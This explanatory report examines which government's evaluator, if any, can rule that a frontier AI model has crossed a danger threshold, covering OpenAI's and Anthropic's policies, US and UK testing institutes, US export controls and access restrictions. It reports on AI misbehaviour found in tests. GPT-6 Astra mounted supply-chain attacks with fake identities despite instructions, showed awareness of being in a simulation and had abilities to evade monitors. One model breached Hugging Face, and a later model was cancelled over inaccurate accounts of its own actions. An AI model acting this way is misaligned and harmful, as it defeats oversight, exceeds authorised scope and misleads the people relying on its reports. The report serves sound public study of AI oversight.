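# Which country's evaluator decides whether a frontier AI model has crossed a danger threshold

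## What is a threshold ruling, and why does it matter which country makes it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or making a biological weapon. Many of these companies have published policies that say what they will do if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised, or a law requires, added safeguards or a pause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website, compares such thresholds to the point at which rising water counts as a flood. Both are set in advance on a continuous scale so that people know when to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen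 company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the elements the policies share.

A threshold ruling is a finding about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which a law, contract or public commitment obliges someone to act on. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test the same models, and these bodies may disagree with each other and with the developer about whether one has crossed a threshold. It matters which country makes the ruling because a government can usually compel only the companies and activities within its jurisdiction, while a dangerous model can cause harm anywhere.

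### A developer's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a working example of such a promise. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's concern is "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

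A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. Equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person supplies only the goal. If OpenAI determines that a model has reached Critical, it has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

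OpenAI decides internally whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff first set the scores on automated tests that would suggest a crossing, then run the tests. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership. The group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

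In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI slowed its work, in part by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it had stronger safeguards for the release. The framework did not require any outside body to agree that Astra had crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were enough.

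OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, Axios reported, but the company still makes the judgments itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says the same advisory group may review the company's determinations and the same board committee oversees them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows slightly more outside involvement. Its older policy set capability levels with required protections and a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on how to choose those reviewers and what access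 they get.

### Why ask anyone else?

The plainest reason is money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slower pace. A company in that position has a conflict of interest, however sincere it is, because a ruling that its model has crossed a threshold would bring delay and lost sales.

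Competition adds a second difficulty. In a post from 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It proposes shared capability thresholds, with proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone moves past each one. It concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment, but doesn't say who would exercise it. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise presents thresholds as an aid to developers' own decisions and to "any potential external oversight that may be required", without saying who would provide that oversight.

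Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for American legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the plan, government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and the rules could block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also lists government authority to block unsafe models among the proposals. Such a law would move the decision from the developer to the United States. Other governments, such as France's or South Korea's, would still have to decide whether to accept the American ruling.

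### Access, findings and rulings

People arguing about who should judge a model often confuse access, threshold findings and threshold rulings, which can exist separately. Access is an evaluator's practical ability to test a model, which depends on the version it gets, how long it has, which tools it can use, and whether the safeguards are on or off. A threshold finding is an evaluator's conclusion, based on tests, about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold ruling is a finding that also obliges somebody to act.

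An evaluator can reach a finding about a model without having the power to make its developer act on it. In 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US government's testing centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre did not need Z.ai's permission because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model. The assessment did not oblige Z.ai to do anything. A ruling can also be made without an outside evaluation. Because OpenAI has publicly bound itself to act on the result, its chief executive can make a ruling on Astra even if no outside evaluator has tested the model. A regulator could in principle rule from a developer's own documents.

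Three public bodies recur in any discussion of who might rule.

- **CAISI.** The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute; the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official tasks, which NIST lists, include voluntary agreements with developers and no power to compel them.
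- **UK AISI.** The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot force a developer to hand over a model or to act on a result.
- **The EU AI Office.** The European Commission created it in 2024 as part of its own staff, and it has kept its name. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, a law that allows the Commission to demand information and impose fines, so it alone of the three has compulsion behind it.

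People disagree about whether an evaluator should have such power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because the role would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The argument has some merit, since a developer has less reason to be open with a tester who can stop its product. But if the evaluator lacks that power, the developer or some other authority decides how much its findings count.

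Evaluators also differ in their funding and in whom they answer to. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that political pressure could mute CAISI's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money and prominence. NIST also tasks CAISI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign government that accepted CAISI's findings as final would be relying on a body with a stated duty to resist such regulation.

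### On what ground could a country claim the decision?

A government that wants its evaluator's finding to bind a developer needs some connection to the developer, the model or the damage. The developer's home country has the most direct connection. The company's headquarters and executives are within its borders, and its legislature can regulate a model at any stage, including the months before release, when a promise like OpenAI's to halt development would apply. But the home country also gets much of the tax revenue, jobs and strategic advantage from a successful model, and people abroad whom its leniency could endanger have no vote there.

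A company can rent computing power in another country, so it may train a model or store its weights there. That country's government can inspect the data centre or order it to shut down. But once the company has copied the weights to servers in other countries, that government can no longer stop the model from running, and once the company has published them, the location of the original hardly matters.

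A market country, where the developer offers the model to users, can set conditions for sale regardless of where the model was built. Developers respond to such conditions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California is OpenAI's home jurisdiction, since the company has its headquarters in San Francisco, and the EU is one of its markets. A market country's rules may come too late, because they take effect when a product reaches customers and a Critical model may be dangerous while it is still in training. A developer can also avoid those rules by giving up the market.

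The last possible ground for a country's claim to rule is that the harm would occur there. Competition law has a version of this, the effects doctrine, which lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The Hugging Face breach shows the appeal for AI, since the model that caused the damage was not on sale to anyone and no market rule would have covered it. But this ground does little to settle which country should rule. A pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack could hit any country, so every country could claim the right, and a threshold is supposed to prompt action before there is a victim whose location could decide between them.

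These grounds allow countries to order different things. The company's home country and the country that hosts the training can stop development. A country where the model is sold can stop sales on its own territory. A country without the company, the computers or the customers can protest, or put pressure on a government that has them.

### The Seoul commitments

Developers from several countries have accepted the same voluntary commitments on thresholds. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which severe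 risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

This text gives governments a modest role. Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party. When companies assess risks, they should consider, "as appropriate", outside test results from sources such as independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies that those governments choose. If details are too sensitive to publish, companies should still share them with trusted actors, including home governments.

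So the commitments favour the developer's base over the other three grounds. Market countries have no role of their own in setting thresholds, though a company could include one among its trusted actors. Of the original sixteen companies, nine were based in the United States and none in the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the summit and already had a testing institute. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

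Even the home government only gives input. The companies assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and they go ahead if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The text doesn't name anyone to decide when a government disagrees with that assessment, or when two governments disagree with each other. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes an agreement by ministers at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Evaluators could then measure against the same thresholds, but someone would still have to decide which measurement counts.

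### Three evaluators, one model

Suppose a developer based in country A trains a model there and plans to sell it in B and C. Like OpenAI, the developer promises in its published policy to halt development if the model can build working exploits for many hardened systems without human help, and not to resume until it has specified adequate safeguards. A and C have testing institutes that work by voluntary agreement. B has a law that lets its regulator forbid sales.

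A's evaluator gets a version of the model with the refusals removed. It sees the model develop exploits for a few hardened systems, decides that a few is not "many", and reports that the model has not crossed the threshold. B's evaluator gives the same version better tools, sees it develop exploits for more of these systems, and reports that it has crossed the threshold. C's evaluator gets only the customer version, which refuses most of the test tasks, and reports that it cannot tell.

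A's negative result does not cancel B's positive one. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may later reveal more capabilities. B's evaluator could still be wrong, for example if it counted systems that were poorly defended. Either way, only B's regulator has the legal power to turn a finding into a ruling, and that ruling covers sales in B but cannot stop the training runs in A.

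The developer must then decide what its own promise requires. It can accept B's finding and halt everywhere, which makes customers in A and C wait because of a test result that their own evaluators did not confirm. Or it can side with A, withhold the model from B and sell it in C, where a criminal could use it to attack a hospital in B. Under the Seoul text, the developer may consider the views of A's government when it sets the threshold, and it assesses for itself whether the model has crossed that threshold.

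If the findings are reversed, A's evaluator says that the model has crossed the threshold and B's says that it has not. B's regulator can permit sales but cannot make the developer supply the model. A's institute cannot order a halt, although A's legislature could pass a law that provides for one. Until it does, the developer can cite B's result and continue training.

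## What power do the US and UK institutes have over a model they test before release?

CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. The agreements, as the two governments have announced them, do not allow either institute to delay or stop a release, even if it finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold. They do give the institutes access to models before the public, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Whether that access gives the institutes power depends on how developers respond to unwelcome results. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows one response in detail.

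### What the agreements provide

The British institute, UK AISI, was the first of the two to test models before release. It had begun by February 2024, according to its progress report that month. In April the British and American institutes signed a partnership to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let experts move between the two bodies, according to UK AISI. No company signed the partnership, so it could not oblige a developer to hand over a model.

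In August 2024, the US institute made its own agreements with developers, signing separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate the models' abilities and risks and reduce those risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement by NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses the institute. The institute also intended to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

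Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". If so, the institute could not have sued a company for no longer sending models. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement, saying it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to continue to lead. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

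The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their emphasis. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety risks and how to reduce them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* focuses on national security, and one stated aim is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI.

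According to the 2026 announcement, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part and send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and CAISI can keep testing a model after its release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide whether to change anything.

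UK AISI has a separate arrangement with each company. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and that December it announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. On 5 May 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, each announced a partnership with Microsoft. UK AISI's partnership covers evaluation of high-risk abilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand harm from AI. By July, UK AISI was also testing whether it could get past the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

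This access can be deep enough to be dangerous. In a 2026 cyber test, UK AISI had AI agents try to break into simulated networks. It gave them live internet access to bring their conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, or filters that block harmful requests, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI disclosed that agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reported 19 events, two involving its model and the rest involving another developer's. UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, but the incident gives developers a reason to limit what they hand over, which they can do under a voluntary agreement.

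### What the announcements leave out

The announcements do not require a developer to wait until the testers have finished, allow an institute to block a release, or set out how to settle a disagreement. The agreements themselves may be more detailed. But an undisclosed right to object would do little to reassure another country's government, which could not know whether anyone had used it.

If a developer does not have to wait for an institute's results, it can hand over a model a few days before a planned launch and launch on schedule, whether or not the testers have reached a conclusion. Even if the institute finishes in time and reports that the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company still decides whether to release it.

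The 2024 partnership lets the US and UK institutes test models together, but the announcements about it don't specify whose conclusion counts if CAISI finds that a model has not crossed a danger threshold and UK AISI finds that it has.

The announcements also leave unclear who decides what to publish, which matters because an institute without legal power relies heavily on publicity. NIST did not name the unreleased models that CAISI had tested, so outsiders cannot tell what CAISI found or whether a developer changed its plans as a result. A developer can also stop sharing models, or its home government can press it to stop, as the US government did in 2026 when it asked for models to be withheld from UK AISI.

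### Who ruled on GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after it declared the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, gives the evidence for that rating. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in the operating system and develop a way to use it to gain higher privileges.

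The outside evidence that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold was weaker than OpenAI's own. Irregular, a private security company, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets. Someone with only Irregular's results could have argued that Astra was still below the threshold. OpenAI relied on its own results and ruled that Astra had reached it, against the company's commercial interest.

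UK AISI also tested Astra before release. The results OpenAI published from those tests cover alignment, which here means whether the model keeps to the limits people set for it, and monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. The card contains no UK AISI finding on whether Astra had reached Critical.

For the alignment test, UK AISI placed Astra in a simulation of a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. Astra sometimes tried to solve the exercise with a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). It created fake identities and made useful contributions to a simulated project to win the developers'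 trust. This kind of behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is higher than the one in OpenAI's card, perhaps because it comes from a different set of runs.

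The comparison with Sol matters more, because OpenAI had told the public that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had evidence for this from some very hard hacking tasks in which it had planted a tempting but forbidden target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. UK AISI tested the same two models for similar behaviour and ranked them in the opposite order. OpenAI's card described UK AISI's results for Astra but gave no supply-chain figure for Sol, so people who read it at launch could not see the conflict.

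Neither result is decisive. OpenAI warned that its test covered only two planted targets. UK AISI named simulation awareness as its test's main limitation, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and may behave differently when it believes they are real. UK AISI also ran its test with the classifiers off, and it acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. It added that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, but could become less reliable as models improve. UK AISI was warning about the model's behaviour and did not conclude that OpenAI should have withheld Astra.

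OpenAI had no duty to wait for UK AISI to finish its monitorability tests, and it released Astra before they had established whether the model evades monitors. UK AISI found that Astra could do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning, which leaves an overseer with less to read. Without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether the model actually does so. It also could not complete tests on longer tasks with tools, where such evasion would matter most, and it said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

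CAISI's role in the case is unclear. The card's account of Astra's outside testing covers UK AISI and several private organisations but not CAISI. CAISI may still have been involved, since it can test in classified settings and a developer need not list every government test in a public document. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access about a week after the launch, too late to affect the decision to release.

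OpenAI therefore decided both that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. UK AISI supplied evidence relevant to the safeguards, because OpenAI had to guard against several dangers, including the model taking harmful action without a malicious user. OpenAI decided how much weight to give that evidence.

### Does access amount to jurisdiction?

The institutes arguably still have some authority over developers, even without a law behind them, because few other bodies can do the work. A minister who doesn't want to take the developer's word on whether a model is dangerous therefore has few alternatives. An outside evaluator needs versions of the model without safeguards, secure computers, specialists in hacking or biology, and tests that the newest models have not already mastered. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test,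 a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Developers also have reasons to act on an institute's findings, and might hold a model back even though no statute requires it. A government test makes a safety claim more credible, which helps explain why OpenAI included UK AISI's unflattering results in its system card. Once a company regularly reports an institute's tests, readers will notice if a later card omits them. Governments also buy AI systems, and evaluators from several American agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, so officials who advise on purchases could learn of a bad result that the public never sees. And a company that released a model against an institute's clear warning would give legislators a good argument for making the tests compulsory.

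There is some evidence that testing and safety improve together. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement. The minister for AI said the institute worked directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models came into wide use. The companies were strengthening their safeguards at the same time, so the figure does not show how much of the improvement came from UK AISI.

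The opposite view is that a finding nobody has to obey is only advice, even if it comes from experts. The British government said UK AISI's report on two years of testing was "not intended to make policy recommendations", which fits this view. The pressure on developers also varies. A company that sells mostly to private customers has less to fear from an unhappy government buyer, and a classified finding creates no public pressure. Fixing a jailbreak is a small burden compared with cancelling a launch, so a developer's cooperation on small repairs is weak evidence that it would accept a ruling that its model was too dangerous to release.

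Better evidence of the institutes' power would be a case in which a developer cancelled a planned release because an institute objected. GPT-6.1 Astra comes close. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but cancelled after finding problems with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how accurately it told users what it had done. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". UK AISI had already reported similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and its results may have made OpenAI more cautious. But OpenAI cited its own internal tests and judged the model against its own standard.

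On the evidence so far, the institutes influence what developers know and what they have to explain in public, but they do not control releases. Without new legislation, a developer could let a named institute decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by promising in its published policy to accept that institute's finding. OpenAI's framework does not include such a promise.

UK AISI's later work on Astra shows what a government can do with a finding in the meantime. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login details. UK AISI still considered the results a minimum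 estimate of what the models could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations that might be attacked to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

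## Can the developer's home government decide who else may test a model?

In 2026 the US government issued a legal order restricting foreign access to American AI models. Press reports say it later asked developers to keep new models from the British institute. Anthropic complied with the order and appears to have complied with the request. Neither step relied on Executive Order 14409, the main US policy on testing frontier models, which disclaims any power to license them. So a home government can decide who else tests a model as long as the developer complies, but it is doubtful whether current US law lets the government force a developer to comply.

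### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy. The order does not itself define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but only for cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make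 a model covered.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not mention foreign testing institutes. UK AISI could perhaps count as a trusted partner, in which case the US government would see the model first and have a say in whether UK AISI saw it. But the stated purpose of giving partners early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits infrastructure operators, such as electricity companies, better than a foreign evaluator.

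Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. But the clause only limits what that section authorises. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

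### The June export controls

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Fable 5, a model Anthropic offered to the public, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

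Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

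British testing had no visible influence on the decision. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister's confirmation on 16 June that UK AISI had both models before release. The Commerce Department did not publish a technical finding that contradicted those tests. It may have had classified evidence, but Britain had no formal way to contest the order even if its evaluators disagreed.

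The letter's legal basis is weak in places. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown pointed out that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

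These doubts matter for testing because an evaluator in another country often uses a model remotely. If remote access is an export, the US government can require a licence before UK AISI or any other foreign institute tests an American model. If it isn't, a developer can let a foreign institute test its model remotely without sending the weights abroad, and the government needs another legal ground to stop it.

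The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved US organisations. The government therefore gave up its formal order but kept a say in who could use the more dangerous model, through an agreement it had negotiated in private.

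### Is the voluntary framework a licensing system?

OpenAI launched its next model while the June controls were still in force. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI publicly confirmed the next day that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

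The administration met technology companies on 4 August to finalise the framework that the executive order required. The framework would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The administration did not publish it, although organisations on the left and right asked for its release in a letter reported in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

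Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is "de facto" licensing, meaning that it works like a licensing system although no law has created one. No single step amounted to licensing, he argues, but the government forced one company's models off the market, and two weeks later a rival agreed to limit its own launch and then waited for approval. He says that after the Anthropic order, any government request carries an implicit threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by late June.

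The White House says that participation is voluntary. But an unnamed senior official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is accurate, the government asked for cooperation and turned to compulsion the same day, which supports Conner's account of the pressure on developers. His comparison with licensing fits the procedure less well, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal a refusal, and outsiders can see neither here.

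Two unnamed people told CNBC that the US government must now approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. If they are right, officials could exclude a foreign institute by leaving it off the list of partners, without issuing an order that a court could review.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

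Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The company said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before its launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. UK AISI had tested an early version of Mythos in April and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

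Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to The Indian Express's account of the letter. The letter leaves open whether Anthropic or the US government made that choice. Some British officials suspected that the US had requested the restriction, but nobody had confirmed this at that point. The Financial Times reported their suspicion, citing an unnamed government source, and Minval Politika, a Russian-language news site, relayed the story.

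Politico reported on 24 September that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation that "they're American companies" and reports that the official called this the policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in a story carried by Business Standard. The British government said publicly only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

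The reported policy fits UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra if US testers saw the model first. It explains the Mythos 5.1 case less well. American organisations had been using that model for more than three weeks when Politico published its story, so a US review before release should have been over by then. Either the review was still under way, or the government or Anthropic had another reason to keep the model in the United States.

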